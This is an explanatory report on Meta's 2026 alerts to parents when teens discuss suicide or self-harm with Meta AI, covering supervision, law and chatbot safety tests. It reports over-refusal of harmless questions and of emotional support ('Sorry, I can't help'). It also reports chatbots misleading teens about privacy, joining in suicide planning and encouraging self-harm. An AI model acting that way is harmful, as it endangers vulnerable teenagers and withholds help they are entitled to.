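# How Meta AI's parental alerts about teen suicide and self-harm work

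## What the alerts are and how they came about

On 16 July 2026, Meta began alerting parents when a teenager's conversation with its chatbot, Meta AI, suggests a risk of suicide or self-harm. The alert goes to a parent who has linked an account to the teenager's, and it comes with expert advice on how to raise the subject. According to Meta's announcement, *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress in Conversations*, a person reviews each flagged chat before an alert goes out. Before the alerts began, Meta AI referred teenagers who mentioned suicidal thoughts to a crisis helpline and suggested they talk to a trusted adult, but Meta did not notify their parents.

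### Meta AI, Teen Accounts and supervision

Meta AI is a general chatbot like ChatGPT. Meta has built it into Instagram, Facebook, Messenger and other products, so a teenager who has Instagram already has a chatbot. Meta also runs AI characters, which are chatbots that each play a persona, and parents have more control over those than over Meta AI. Ortutay (2025), in *With half of teens regularly turning to AI companions*, reported that Meta's planned controls would let parents switch off one-on-one chats with every character but not with Meta AI. Parents who worry about what their child tells Meta AI therefore have only a stricter content setting and, since July, the alerts.

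A Teen Account is the restricted account that Meta applies automatically to anyone it believes is under 18. The minimum age for Instagram and Facebook is 13, according to ABC News' *Meta says it will alert parents if teen AI chats suggest suicide* (2026), so Teen Accounts are meant for people aged 13 to 17. They start in what Meta calls a 13+ content setting, which also applies to conversations with Meta AI. In that setting, Meta trains the chatbot to refuse things like sexual or romantic conversation and requests for cocktail recipes. Parents can choose a stricter setting, Limited Content, in which Meta AI refuses a wider range of prompts.

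Supervision is optional and separate from Teen Accounts, though the two are easy to confuse because Meta usually mentions them together. Supervision is a set of tools that links a parent's account to a teenager's. The parent has to enable it and make the link before any alert can arrive, according to *Meta AI can now alert parents when teens discuss self-harm* on the technology site iGeeksBlog. A teenager can have a Teen Account, with all its default restrictions, but no supervising parent. If that teenager talks to Meta AI about suicide or self-harm, nobody at home will get an alert.

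### From the 2025 criticism to the 2026 alerts

Meta's chatbots came under heavy criticism in August 2025, when Reuters reported that an internal Meta rulebook had permitted them to hold romantic conversations with children. Later that month, the Washington Post reported on tests by Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, in which Meta AI had gone along with talk of suicide from accounts registered to teenagers. That August, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide, also sued Meta's competitor OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had coached their son.

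Both companies announced changes within weeks. Meta said it was now blocking its chatbots from talking with teenagers about suicide, self-harm, disordered eating and inappropriate romance, and was directing them to expert resources, Claims Journal reported in early September. Only OpenAI promised that parents would be able to link their accounts to a teenager's and receive a notice when the system detected "acute distress". OpenAI had therefore made public the basic design of Meta's alert, in which the company notifies a linked parent when a chat looks dangerous, about ten months before Meta launched its own. Ryan McBain, a policy researcher at the RAND Corporation who had just published a study of how ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude answer questions about suicide, called the changes at OpenAI and Meta "incremental steps". McBain complained that, without independent benchmarks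 and enforceable standards, the public was relying on the companies to regulate themselves.

On 17 October 2025 Meta announced its first parental controls for AI, to start early the next year. Parents would be able to turn off AI characters, block individual ones, and get "insights" into what their children discussed with the characters, though not the full chats. As Ortutay described them, the controls did not include a warning for parents whose child might be in danger. Ortutay also cites a Common Sense Media study in which more than 70% of teenagers had used AI companions and half used them regularly.

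Meta announced the first alerts of that kind on 26 February 2026 in *New Alerts to Let Parents Know if Their Teen May Need Support*. Instagram would notify supervising parents when a teenager repeatedly searched for suicide or self-harm terms in a short time. Meta added that it was building similar alerts for conversations with its AI, because it knew teenagers were "increasingly turning to AI for support". The search alerts went first to the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and Canada. In May Meta began extending them to the European Union, Brazil and India, and by 13 August supervising parents everywhere could get them.

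In April 2026, after promising the alerts, Meta introduced topic insights, a list of the general subjects a teenager has recently raised with Meta AI. Capital Brief's *Meta rolls out self-harm alerts for teen accounts* notes that parents already had this list when the AI chat alerts arrived. But parents have to open the list themselves, and those who don't may miss a worrying week.

Meta launched the AI chat alerts on 16 July, a little under five months after promising them, in the same four countries where it had first launched the search alerts. It said supervising parents in the rest of the world would have them by the end of the year. In the same announcement, Meta extended the Limited Content setting to Meta AI and said it was building a way to contact emergency services when a chat suggests that an adult or teenager is at imminent risk of suicide.

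Meta had tied both kinds of alert to Instagram's supervision tools before it added Facebook on 29 October 2026. Bell (2026), in *Meta will now alert parents if teens 'repeatedly' search for self-harm content*, reported that Meta would alert parents to repeated searches on Facebook and to conversations with Meta AI. ABC 10 News San Diego's *Interactive* (2026), published the same day, described the feature as covering Instagram, Facebook and Meta AI.

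### The trials

Meta announced the search alerts, and promised the AI ones, during two trials over harm to children. *As Meta battles addiction claims in court* (Ortutay, 2026) reported that day that the Los Angeles trial concerned whether Meta's platforms deliberately addict and harm minors, and the New Mexico one whether the company had failed to protect children from sexual exploitation. Meta lost both cases, and the New Mexico verdict was for $375 million, according to ABC News. The Next Web's *Meta will alert parents to teens’ self-harm chats with its AI* (2026) reported in July that the company was appealing both results. Thousands of families, along with school districts and government bodies, have brought similar claims against Meta and other social media companies.

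The trials may have prompted the alerts. Josh Golin, who runs the children's advocacy group Fairplay, said in February that Instagram was acting "because the company is currently on trial". The timing fits, but it is weaker evidence for the AI chat alerts than for the search alerts. Neither trial was mainly about Meta AI, and Meta had started restricting what its chatbots discuss with teenagers months earlier, after the August 2025 reports.

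Regulators were also pressing Meta. The US Federal Trade Commission opened a fact-finding inquiry involving the company in September 2025. In July 2026, about a week before the launch, the European Commission issued preliminary findings that Facebook and Instagram had failed to mitigate the risks of addictive design and that their parental controls were too hard to use, as Capital Brief reports. The European findings can't have prompted the alerts, which Meta had promised in February, but they may have influenced the timing of the July announcement. Because Meta was under pressure from many sides, the dates alone can't show which pressure led it to build the alerts, or whether it would have built them anyway.

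### What the law requires

Legislators have started to write the enforceable standards that McBain found missing. For example, California's SB 243 (in force) and Canada's Bill C-34 (not in force) cover what a chatbot must do when a user talks about suicide, but neither requires the company to tell a parent.

SB 243 became law in October 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to "companion chatbots", roughly those able to meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship over many conversations. It is debatable whether a general assistant such as Meta AI is one. The operator of a companion chatbot must have and publish a protocol for suicidal thoughts and self-harm, and must refer users who express such thoughts to a crisis service such as a hotline. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also tell the user that the chatbot is an AI and remind them at least every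 three hours to take a break. From July 2027, operators must report yearly to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, including how many crisis referrals they made. The law as signed does not require operators to alert parents.

Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, is similar. *Canada’s Bill C-34* (Sookman, 2026) traces parts of it to the growing body of US state laws on companion chatbots. Its crisis rule is the stricter of the two. Section 51 of the first-reading text published by the Parliament of Canada requires a chatbot to "immediately interrupt its interaction with the user" and direct the user to a crisis service when the user expresses suicidal thoughts or an intention to self-harm. The service must suit the situation, be available at that moment and let the user interact with a human being. A list of phone numbers that included closed lines would presumably not comply. The requirement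 to interrupt could also be difficult for Meta, which says it is using clinicians' feedback to make sure that Meta AI doesn't shut such conversations down too abruptly.

The chatbot provisions in Canada's Bill C-34, sections 48 to 58, do not require companies to notify a parent. The bill does address warnings to the police about danger to others. Section 17 tells the new regulator, the Digital Safety Commission, to issue guidelines on when a service should notify the Royal Canadian Mounted Police that a user may kill or seriously injure another person. This is partly explained by a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Global News reported that the teenager who carried it out had been flagged for behaviour on ChatGPT, and DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada’s Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026) describes the crisis rule as "almost certainly" a response to the shooting. Regulations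 could still add a duty to tell parents, because section 52 requires operators to take any further measures the regulations set for users who express suicidal thoughts, but no such regulations exist yet.

C-34 could affect Meta's alerts in two less direct ways, the first of which is by requiring Meta to disclose information about them. Section 58 would make the operator of a regulated chatbot file and publish a digital safety plan, which must include information about any measures that protect children beyond those the law requires. The alerts appear to be such a measure, so this would apply to them if Meta AI counts as a regulated chatbot, which depends on a user threshold the government has yet to set. Meta could leave confidential technical details out of the public version, but the Commission would still be entitled to an account of them.

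The bill would also affect which teens have an account for a parent to supervise. It bars children under 16 from holding accounts on designated social media services unless the Commission exempts the service, but it sets no minimum age for chatbots. Marc Miller, the minister responsible, told reporters that it was too soon for one. If the government designates Instagram and the Commission doesn't exempt it, a Canadian 14-year-old would lose the account through which a parent supervises but could still legally talk to chatbots.

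None of this is in force, and the bill has not passed, although at least one aggregator has listed it as law. The government introduced it on 10 June 2026. In late August, the Parliament of Canada's official record of the bill, *Safe Social Media Act* (2026), showed it at second reading in the House of Commons, without royal assent. It was still waiting for its second-reading debate on 23 October, according to *‘Waiting too long’* (Griffin, 2026). *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (Geist, 2026) reports that after several days of debate the bill went to the Commons heritage committee, which planned at least 16 hours of hearings from the week of 16 November.

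The most recent account, MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026), is dated 5 December. At that point, the committee had one day of public testimony left and was due to consider amendments in the new year. The government has a majority, so the bill will probably pass the Commons in some form, but it will then need Senate approval. Even if the bill passed quickly, the crisis rule wouldn't take effect soon. Miller expected the Commission to take 18 months to set up, and DLA Piper warns that it may be years before every provision applies.

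## Which teenagers and parents are covered

Meta can alert a parent about a conversation with Meta AI only if four things are true at once:

1. Meta recognises the account as a teenager's.
2. A parent supervises that account.
3. The family is in a country where Meta has launched the AI chat alerts.
4. The conversation takes place in a product where Meta checks for signs of risk.

If any of these conditions isn't met, the chatbot may still point the teenager to a helpline, but the parent gets no alert. The supervision requirement probably excludes the most teenagers, because a parent has to set it up and the teenager has to agree to it.

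### How supervision starts and ends

Meta requires a supervising parent to be over 18 and the teenager to be between 13 and 17, or between 14 and 17 in some regions. To set up supervision, a parent opens Family Center, Meta's hub for parental controls, picks which of the teenager's profiles to supervise and sends an invitation, or shares a link if the profile is hard to find. Supervision begins when the teenager accepts. A teenager can also send the parent a request, which the parent has to accept. According to Meta's *Set up supervision*, an invitation expires after seven days, and the parent then has to create a new one.

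Meta's *Support your teen with supervision* says that each teenager can have only one supervising parent, while a parent can supervise up to five accounts. If the parents are separated, an alert would go to the one who supervises the account, and the other would find out only if somebody in the family told them. Teenagers can change who supervises them, so they have some say over which adult would get an alert. Meta tells them that the supervisor should be a parent or guardian, but its published enrolment steps don't include any proof of the relationship.

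A teenager can refuse a supervision request, but those under 16 need a parent's agreement to loosen their safety settings. If someone declines the request, Meta won't let the teenager change those settings until they turn 16.

Either side can also end supervision at any time, and the teenager doesn't have to reach a certain age first. Meta notifies the parent immediately if the teenager leaves, and it notifies the teenager if the parent does. Supervision also ends if either blocks the other, and Meta notifies the person who was blocked. A guide on iGeeksBlog says a parent must approve a teenager's request to leave, but this contradicts Meta's help pages, which are the better authority. The guide also says supervision ends automatically at 18, which fits Meta's age limits.

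A teenager who doesn't want a parent to hear about a conversation can leave supervision before having it. The parent would learn that supervision had ended, but not why. That notice might prompt some parents to ask how things are going.

The one exception to this agreement requirement is Meta Horizon, the company's virtual-reality platform, where children aged 10 to 12 can have parent-managed accounts. Meta sets up supervision for those accounts automatically. It has described the AI chat alerts only as a feature for teenagers, so it is unclear whether they would cover these children.

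### Which products count

At launch, Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress* offered the alerts to parents "using Instagram supervision tools" but didn't name the apps where a teenager's "Meta AI chat" could trigger one. 9to5Mac's *Meta AI can now alert parents when their teens discuss self-harm* listed Instagram, Facebook and Meta Horizon. The two accounts are compatible, since parents may have needed to supervise the teenager on Instagram to get alerts about chats in all three. But Meta's announcement doesn't confirm the longer list, and Instagram is the only product that was certainly included from the first day.

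The position in early December 2026 looks like this:

| Product | Can a parent supervise it? | Does it have AI chat alerts? |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | Yes | Yes, since July 2026 |
| Facebook | Yes | Yes since October 2026, possibly since July |
| Meta Horizon | Yes | Possibly: 9to5Mac listed it in July |
| Messenger | Yes | Unclear |
| Meta AI app and website | Yes, since October 2026 | Unclear |
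| Meta's AI glasses | Yes, for chats with Meta AI | Unclear |
| WhatsApp | Not among the apps Meta names | Probably not |

Facebook is included because of the 29 October change that Bell reported. Parents who supervise a teenager on Facebook most likely now get both search alerts and AI chat alerts, which previously required Instagram supervision. Scripps News' *Interactive* (2026) described the feature as spanning "Instagram, Facebook, and Meta AI", which is harder to interpret because "Meta AI" is the name of both the chatbot inside the other apps and a separate app. If Scripps News meant the app, the alerts reach further than they did in July.

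The supervision tools that Meta released in April covered only the chatbot inside its other apps, so parents could not use them to oversee a teenager's activity in the separate Meta AI app. *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported that Meta began extending supervision to that app on 5 October. Parents can now get topic insights for the app and switch their teenager to the Limited Content setting there. *Meta Expands Parental Supervision Tools Amid Mounting Safety Concerns* (MediaPost, 2026) described this as a global release.

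Neither of those two tools is an alert, and Meta doesn't mention alerts in its list of what parents can do in the Meta AI app. But Meta's list for Instagram leaves them out too, even though Instagram has them. Similarly, the Instagram part of Meta's questions and answers for parents describes the search alerts but not the AI ones. Meta's help pages seem to lag behind its products, so a missing entry is poor evidence of whether a feature exists.

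Meta hasn't clearly said whether it checks teenagers' Messenger chats with its chatbot for signs of risk, though it presumably could. Meta's *Helping Parents Understand the Conversations Their Teens Are Having With AI* (2026) included Messenger when it introduced topic insights in April, so Meta was already sorting those chats by subject. Meta also tells parents that supervision "covers conversations with Meta AI on AI glasses" but gives no details about alerts for them.

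WhatsApp also has Meta AI built in, but Meta doesn't name WhatsApp among the apps a parent can supervise. Without supervision there is no linked parent to alert, so a teenager's conversation with the chatbot on WhatsApp could go unreported. WhatsApp is one of the ways Meta may send parents its separate alerts about a teenager's Instagram searches.

The alerts are for conversations with Meta AI. Meta's *Parents and guardians can see insights about what their teens ask* says that users under 18 can currently chat only with Meta AI, and that Meta has removed the ways into chats with its AI characters, which are chatbots with personas, from their accounts. The alerts' focus on Meta AI would be a serious limit if teenagers were also confiding in the characters. If Meta brings the characters back for teenagers, it will have to decide whether the alerts apply to those chats.

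### Which countries are included

The alerts launched in the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and Canada, the only countries where they are definitely running. Meta promised a global release by the end of 2026, but with less than a month left, it is unclear how far the rollout has progressed.

Meta probably started with those four countries because of language. When it first announced parental controls for AI, in *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens* (2025), it planned to release them first in English in the same four countries. It added that it had to make changes affecting billions of users "with care". Meta has a further reason to go slowly with alerts about suicide, because it has to recognise a worrying conversation in each new language before it can tell a parent about one.

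At launch, parents elsewhere, such as in Brazil, did not get alerts about a teenager's talk of suicide with the chatbot, but they could easily think they did. Meta began offering topic insights in Brazil in April and search alerts, which are now worldwide, in May. Since October, supervision has also extended to the Meta AI app. A parent there may have received several notices about these features and could reasonably assume that one of them covered conversations about suicide with the chatbot.

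### Why Australia's alerts start at 16

In Australia, the alerts cover only Teen Accounts belonging to 16- and 17-year-olds, Capital Brief reported. Elsewhere, they can apply from age 13. The difference almost certainly comes from Australian law, which since December 2025 has required big social media platforms, including Instagram and Facebook, to keep under-16s from holding accounts.

Some Australians under 16 will still be on Instagram because they gave a false age. If a 14-year-old has claimed to be 16, Meta will treat the account as a 16-year-old's, and a parent could in principle supervise it and get alerts, but the parent would then be helping the child stay on a platform that is meant to exclude them. Meta's alerts don't cover a 14-year-old who obeys the rule and talks to another company's chatbot instead. The same could happen in Canada if it passes Bill C-34 and applies the bill's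 age limit to Instagram.

### How many teenagers have a supervising parent

The only relevant figure Meta has given is from April 2026, when it wrote that the number of US teenagers enrolled in supervision had more than doubled "since last year". Meta didn't say how many were enrolled.

This is hard to interpret without a starting point. If 4% of American teenagers on Meta's apps had a supervising parent in 2025, doubling that share would still leave more than nine in ten not covered by the alerts. If 30% did, most would now be covered. Both are consistent with what Meta wrote. The figure also excludes the other three launch countries and predates the AI chat alerts by three months. Those alerts may have persuaded more parents to enrol.

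Even an exact count of supervised teenagers would only be an upper limit on how many the alerts cover. The April figure is for supervision in general, but Meta initially tied the alerts to supervision on Instagram. A teenager whose parent supervised only their use of a Horizon headset might have been counted without being covered.

Enrolment may be low, since supervision is off by default and needs two people's agreement. The European Commission's July complaint about hard-to-use parental controls, which Capital Brief covered, also suggests this. Meta has since made it possible to supervise a teenager on several apps with a single invitation, which should increase enrolment.

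### Who is left out

Teenagers without a supervising parent are surely the largest group. CTV News reported that when the alerts launched, one of the main reservations of experts who spoke to the Canadian Press was that the alerts depend on Instagram's supervision tools, which not every parent uses. The families who do enrol may also be unusual. A teenager who gets on badly with their parents seems less likely to accept an invitation, and more likely to take a problem to a chatbot than to someone at home. If so, the alerts would miss a disproportionate number of the teenagers whose parents know least about how they are doing. This is a guess about who enrols, since Meta's one figure doesn't break enrolment down.

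Teenagers can also avoid the alerts by using a second account that isn't supervised. Instagram says a teenager with several accounts has to set up or accept supervision from each one separately. A parent can select more than one profile when sending an invitation, but only profiles the parent knows about. A teenager who is supervised on an account for family could therefore talk to Meta AI on a separate account for friends without triggering an alert. A teenager who borrows an adult's account wouldn't trigger one either.

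Meta treats a 15-year-old who signed up as a 19-year-old as an adult unless it detects the false age. AI News' *Meta expands parental controls for teen AI use across its platforms* described how Meta uses AI to find accounts that probably belong to teenagers even when the user claims to be older. The alerts don't cover teenagers it misses at all, even if a parent wants them, because Meta allows supervision only for accounts with a teenager's age. A parent who tries to enrol such an account should discover the problem, but one who assumes that the Teen Account restrictions are already in place may not.

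Meta's alerts don't cover what a teenager types into other companies' chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Google's Gemini or a companion app, even if a parent supervises the teenager's Instagram account. In 2025, OpenAI promised its own notices for parents with linked accounts, but a family that wants both has to set up both, and a teenager who knows that one company alerts parents can move to another that doesn't. Shauna Pomerantz, a professor of child and youth studies at Brock University in Ontario, told the Canadian Press that the alerts were a step in the right direction but that Meta and parents had to be honest about how good young people are at getting around surveillance, according to CTV News. Pomerantz was mostly thinking of teenagers who choose words the system won't catch, but switching to a different chatbot is even easier.

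## What Meta AI says to the teenager

Meta says that when a teenager mentions thoughts of suicide or self-harm, the chatbot directs them to crisis helplines and encourages them to contact a parent or another trusted adult, such as a counsellor. The reply doesn't depend on whether a parent is supervising the teenager.

Meta AI's reply to the teenager doesn't depend on an alert. The teenager sees it in the chat straight away, while the parent gets an alert only after a separate AI system flags the conversation and a person reviews it. Presumably, the chatbot could give a helpline in a chat that never leads to an alert, or miss a hint that the flagging system catches.

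Meta describes the reply but hasn't published its wording. It also hasn't explained what the chatbot does if the teenager turns down the helpline and keeps talking, or how it answers a teenager who asks whether the chat is private. In *Written Testimony of Robbie Torney*, Torney (2025), Common Sense Media's director of AI programmes, described one of the organisation's 2025 tests to a US Senate subcommittee. A tester posing as a 14-year-old made an explicit suicide threat and then asked about privacy, and Meta AI answered that the conversations were private. That answer would now mislead a supervised teenager, because a reviewer may read the chat and a parent may get an alert.

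### The 13+ and Limited Content settings

The default 13+ setting is named after film ratings. Meta says that it drew on the criteria for 13+ films and on feedback from parents, and that the resulting guidelines are stricter on things like risky stunts and profanity. The comparison with films gives parents a rough idea of how much swearing to expect, but it is much less useful for working out what a chatbot should say to a child who is thinking about suicide. Meta has a separate rule for suicide, which is one of the "sensitive topics" it restricts for everyone under 18.

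Meta hasn't listed the extra prompts the chatbot declines under Limited Content or described any change to the crisis reply. A parent who turns the setting on can therefore expect the chatbot to decline more prompts, but has no particular reason to expect it to handle a crisis better.

A teenager might start a conversation by talking about loneliness or a falling-out with friends and mention suicide only later, if at all. Meta hasn't said whether the Limited Content setting blocks those earlier topics. If it does, some teenagers will leave before they write anything that would lead Meta AI to offer a helpline.

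### Whether to refuse or keep talking

Meta has described the chatbot's approach to suicide in two ways that don't quite match. According to its help page in mid-2026, Meta AI "will not engage" with teenagers on the subject and points them to help resources when appropriate. A tip for parents on the same page adds that when mental health comes up, the chatbot is designed to direct teenagers to outside resources "rather than have a chat". But in the July announcement, Meta said it wanted the chatbot to acknowledge the teenager's feelings and not end the conversation too abruptly.

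A single reply could fit both descriptions if the chatbot responded kindly, gave a helpline and declined to discuss suicide any further. The difference shows when the teenager writes back, because a chatbot that won't engage can do little except repeat the referral. The help page may describe older behaviour, since the July wording was about improvements that Meta was still making. Meta's position had already softened a little by November 2025, when a spokesperson told Education Week (2025) that the company trained its AIs not to engage in "age-inappropriate discussions" of suicide, which leaves room for age-appropriate ones.

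Refusing is risky because the teenager may take it as rejection. Common Sense Media's 2025 assessment, *Meta AI*, found that the chatbot often answered requests for emotional support with "Sorry, I can't help". Other companies' chatbots have had similar problems. In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025), AI safety researchers and therapists tested a model in conversations where the user gradually disclosed more risk factors for suicide. The model appeared to become less supportive as the user disclosed more.

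A chatbot can also refuse questions that carry almost no risk. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026), a primer, reports that in the RAND study by McBain and colleagues, ChatGPT wouldn't directly answer a question about the best online resources for someone having suicidal thoughts, and Gemini wouldn't give the number of people who die by suicide in the United States each year. Yet the researchers also got direct answers to some questions about how lethal different means are, where a refusal would have been right.

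Engaging with the teenager is risky because each further reply could be wrong, and because the chatbot may take the place of a person. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, a review, cites a survey of 3,466 American adolescents in which 14.7% reported that a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves. The survey relied on teenagers' memories and wasn't specifically about Meta AI, but even a much lower true figure would be alarming.

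Experts disagree about how much a chatbot should say. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2025) argues for a rapid handoff, in which the chatbot gives crisis resources, urges the teenager to contact a trusted adult and doesn't ask follow-up questions that invite more chat. It even objects to a chatbot offering to stay with a teenager who is deciding whom to contact. *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a chatbot test that 12 clinicians helped design, calls for more conversation. Its criteria require a chatbot to check for immediate danger and to keep encouraging the teenager to get help until the teenager is safe. A chatbot that mentions help once and moves on doesn't get full marks.

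Meta's July aim seems better than a flat refusal, since a teenager who has just disclosed something frightening could easily feel dismissed if given only a phone number. But that aim is harder to carry out safely than a refusal.

### The clinicians' review

To improve the replies, Meta sought feedback from more than 75 clinicians who specialize in teenagers' mental health. They reviewed the AI's responses to hundreds of prompts about suicide and self-harm and told Meta whether the responses were appropriate for teenagers, what worked well and what could be improved. Ji-yeon Lee, a psychologist quoted in Meta's announcement, said the review also considered the wider conversation, follow-up and different levels of risk. If so, it was more demanding than a check of individual answers.

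Meta hasn't published the prompts or the results, so outsiders don't know what share of the responses the clinicians found appropriate, which version of the model produced them, or whether the replies improved afterwards. They also don't know how often the clinicians disagreed, which could be quite often. When three clinicians independently rated each of 30 simulated chats for SAFE-Teen, their agreement was 0.55 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. They found it particularly hard to agree on how far a chatbot should probe for risk when probing might introduce new worries. Meta's clinicians probably gave it some conflicting advice too, and Meta would have had to choose which to follow.

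One internal figure became public through the New Mexico trial. GMT8 Press (2026) reported that Meta's testing, in a report dated to June 2025, found a 54.8% failure rate on suicide and self-harm. This figure is a poor guide to the present chatbot because the test came before Meta's restrictions of August 2025. The rate in ordinary chats could also have been much lower, since companies often write test prompts to provoke bad answers. The test does show that Meta measures these failures and could publish a newer figure.

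Meta has also collected its competitors' answers. According to a WIRED investigation described in The Decoder's *Meta secretly tested ChatGPT, Gemini and Character.AI*, workers for a Meta contractor posed as minors and sent those chatbots more than 45,000 prompts in one round in August 2025. Many prompts read as if they came from children in crisis. Meta called this standard safety testing and said it didn't train its models on the answers. Meta may well know how Meta AI compares with its rivals, but it hasn't told parents.

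### Common Sense Media's tests of Meta AI

Common Sense Media released its first assessment of Meta AI in August 2025, after testing it with psychiatrists from Stanford Medicine's Brainstorm lab. The testers used accounts with teenagers' ages on Instagram, WhatsApp, Facebook and the Meta AI app. Torney testified that only about one in five conversations got an appropriate crisis response, even when the prompts clearly contained suicide or self-harm content. In some chats, Meta AI took part in planning a joint suicide. Common Sense Media (2025) recommended that nobody under 18 use it.

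Torney gave the one-in-five figure without saying how many conversations it was based on, and the assessment also covered AI characters, which teenagers can no longer use. The result was still very bad, because clear statements about suicide are the easiest kind to recognise. The Washington Post reviewed the tests and, according to Torney, independently corroborated many of the findings. Torney also said that testers were still getting harmful answers on 12 September, after Meta announced its changes, although the example in the testimony was about disordered eating.

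The assessment also recommended that Meta add human review for sensitive conversations and give parents more oversight. The 2026 alerts provide some of each, but only for supervised teenagers.

Common Sense Media and the Stanford psychiatrists tested Meta AI again for a November 2025 report, alongside ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Meta AI was then running on Llama 4, an earlier Meta model, and the testers again used teen accounts. They tried single messages and long conversations across 13 mental health conditions. All four chatbots had improved significantly at responding to explicit statements about suicide or self-harm. In short exchanges, they generally gave crisis lines, took the statement seriously and encouraged the teenager to contact a trusted adult, which is essentially the reply Meta describes.

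The long conversations went much worse. In one, Meta AI raised the possibility of disordered eating, then dropped it as soon as the tester denied it. In another, a tester described symptoms of psychosis, and Meta AI asked interested questions but never suggested getting help. All the chatbots except ChatGPT also claimed not to know the user's age, even when the account included it.

These examples aren't about suicide, and Common Sense Media gave no failure rates, so we can't tell how far Meta AI had moved from one in five. Meta's spokesperson objected that the testing came before "important updates to make AI safer for teens".

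No one seems to have publicly retested Meta AI in 2026. In May, Common Sense Media's *Youth AI Safety Institute* page still listed Meta AI as an "Unacceptable Risk" and had no newer assessment. The group's October test was of a competitor, as Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*.

In April 2026, Meta switched the Meta AI app and website in the United States to a new model, Muse Spark, which was due on Instagram, Facebook, Messenger and WhatsApp within weeks, according to Aivensa's *Muse Spark lifts Meta AI app into App Store top five* (2026). The Common Sense Media results therefore describe a version of the chatbot that most teenagers probably no longer use.

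### How Meta's newer model performs

SAFE-Teen, published in November 2026, is the closest thing to a current test. Mock and colleagues ran 32,555 simulated conversations with 18 chatbot configurations, two of which used Meta's Muse Spark 1.3. Clinicians wrote the scenarios, one AI model played teenagers aged 13 to 17, and another graded the chatbots' replies against 22 safety criteria. The researchers ran the scenarios with and without a "teen-aware" instruction, which gave the chatbot the user's age range and told it to prioritise safety and encourage support from trusted people.

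The table gives Muse Spark's failure rates at two levels of reasoning, meaning how much the model works through before it replies.

| Risk area | Minimal reasoning, no instruction | Minimal reasoning, teen-aware | Extra-high reasoning, no instruction | Extra-high reasoning, teen-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acute harm, including suicide and self-harm | 33.5% | 19.8% | 25.6% | 11.3% |
| Medical and therapeutic boundaries | 29.1% | 10.1% | 13.9% | 4.5% |
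| Emotional dependence and romance | 70.2% | 8.9% | 56.2% | 3.2% |

Muse Spark had the lowest overall failure rate of any configuration, 7.5%, when it used extra-high reasoning and the teen-aware instruction. Each scenario had several versions in which the teenager reacted differently, and a chatbot that failed a criterion in any version failed it for the whole scenario.

This is encouraging for Meta, but Mock and colleagues tested the model through Meta's developer interface, not in Meta AI itself. They based their teen-aware instruction on OpenAI's principles for users under 18, while Meta AI has its own instructions and safeguards for teenagers, which could make it safer or less safe than the test suggests. It is also unclear how much reasoning Meta AI uses when it chats with a teenager. Reasoning takes time and money, so a free chatbot inside Instagram may use something closer to the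 minimal setting, where the acute-harm rate was 19.8% even with the instruction.

The acute-harm category also includes abuse, violence and eating disorders. For suicide specifically, the researchers published results only for all the chatbots together. When a teenager showed signs of suicide risk without mentioning suicide, the chatbots failed to respond properly in 52% of cases, and the teen-aware instruction made no difference. When a teenager had recently self-harmed, the chatbots failed to check for suicidal intent and injury about 75% of the time. Muse Spark may do better, but the published figures don't show whether it does, so a teenager who only hints at suicide may never see the crisis reply.

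A good first reply may not be enough, because the teenager can refuse help. The researchers examined the saved reasoning that some chatbots produce before answering. In 6% of cases, the reasoning mentioned a risk but then skipped or delayed a step that the criteria required, almost always because the teenager had refused help. The grader failed 68% of those replies. A chatbot that accepts a refusal may sound considerate even as it stops trying to connect the teenager with a person.

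### Tests of other chatbots

Other recent studies of how chatbots handle suicide didn't test Meta AI, but they help show what can go wrong. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, a research review, found that most chatbots gave crisis resources in tests that imitated how teenagers talk about suicide. But it also describes a test of ChatGPT by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, with a fictional 13-year-old struggling with self-harm. ChatGPT gave harmful content 44% of the time.

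*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) compared public chatbots in 960 simulated 20-turn conversations with users in a suicidal crisis, including a teenage boy and a teenage girl. An AI grader judged separately whether the chatbot recognised the danger and whether its replies were harmful.

Chatbots that recognised the danger often still replied unsafely. Grok 4.3 recognised it in 85% of conversations, yet 82.5% of its conversations contained at least five instances of harmful behaviour, such as validating hopeless beliefs or discouraging professional care. The same was true of 16.7% of GPT-5.5's conversations and 10% of Claude Sonnet 5's. These differences are so large that a parent can't infer how Meta AI behaves from a test of another company's chatbot. Better detection for the alerts also wouldn't necessarily make Meta AI's replies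 safer.

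## How a conversation is flagged and reviewed

Before Meta sends an alert, an AI system flags the conversation and a person reviews it. Meta has described these steps in a few sentences and hasn't published any figures on how well they work. Studies of similar systems suggest that the AI would raise many false alarms on its own, so the accuracy of the alerts depends heavily on the reviewers and on what they do when they aren't sure.

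### What Meta has disclosed

Meta consulted parents and experts about which conversations warrant an alert. It then built "a dedicated AI system" to find them, based on signals it developed with experts. Its one example is a chat in which a teenager makes a clear reference to hurting themselves, "even if that reference is subtle". Meta probably means that the wording can be indirect as long as the meaning is clear. Most adults would take it as a warning if a teenager told the chatbot that their family would be better off without them, even though the remark doesn't mention suicide.

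The clinicians' review and the tests by Common Sense Media covered the chatbot's replies, so they aren't evidence about the separate detection system.

Meta says it has people review flagged chats because the alerts are distressing for parents to receive. It says it will review all flagged chats "as we continue to improve our detection", which suggests that it might review fewer once it trusts the AI system more, though it hasn't said that it plans to.

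If a teenager's intent is unclear, Meta will "err on the side of caution and alert the parent". It accepts that some parents will get an alert when there is no real cause for concern. Meta calls this approach "the right starting point" and says it will keep monitoring the results, so it could change the rule later.

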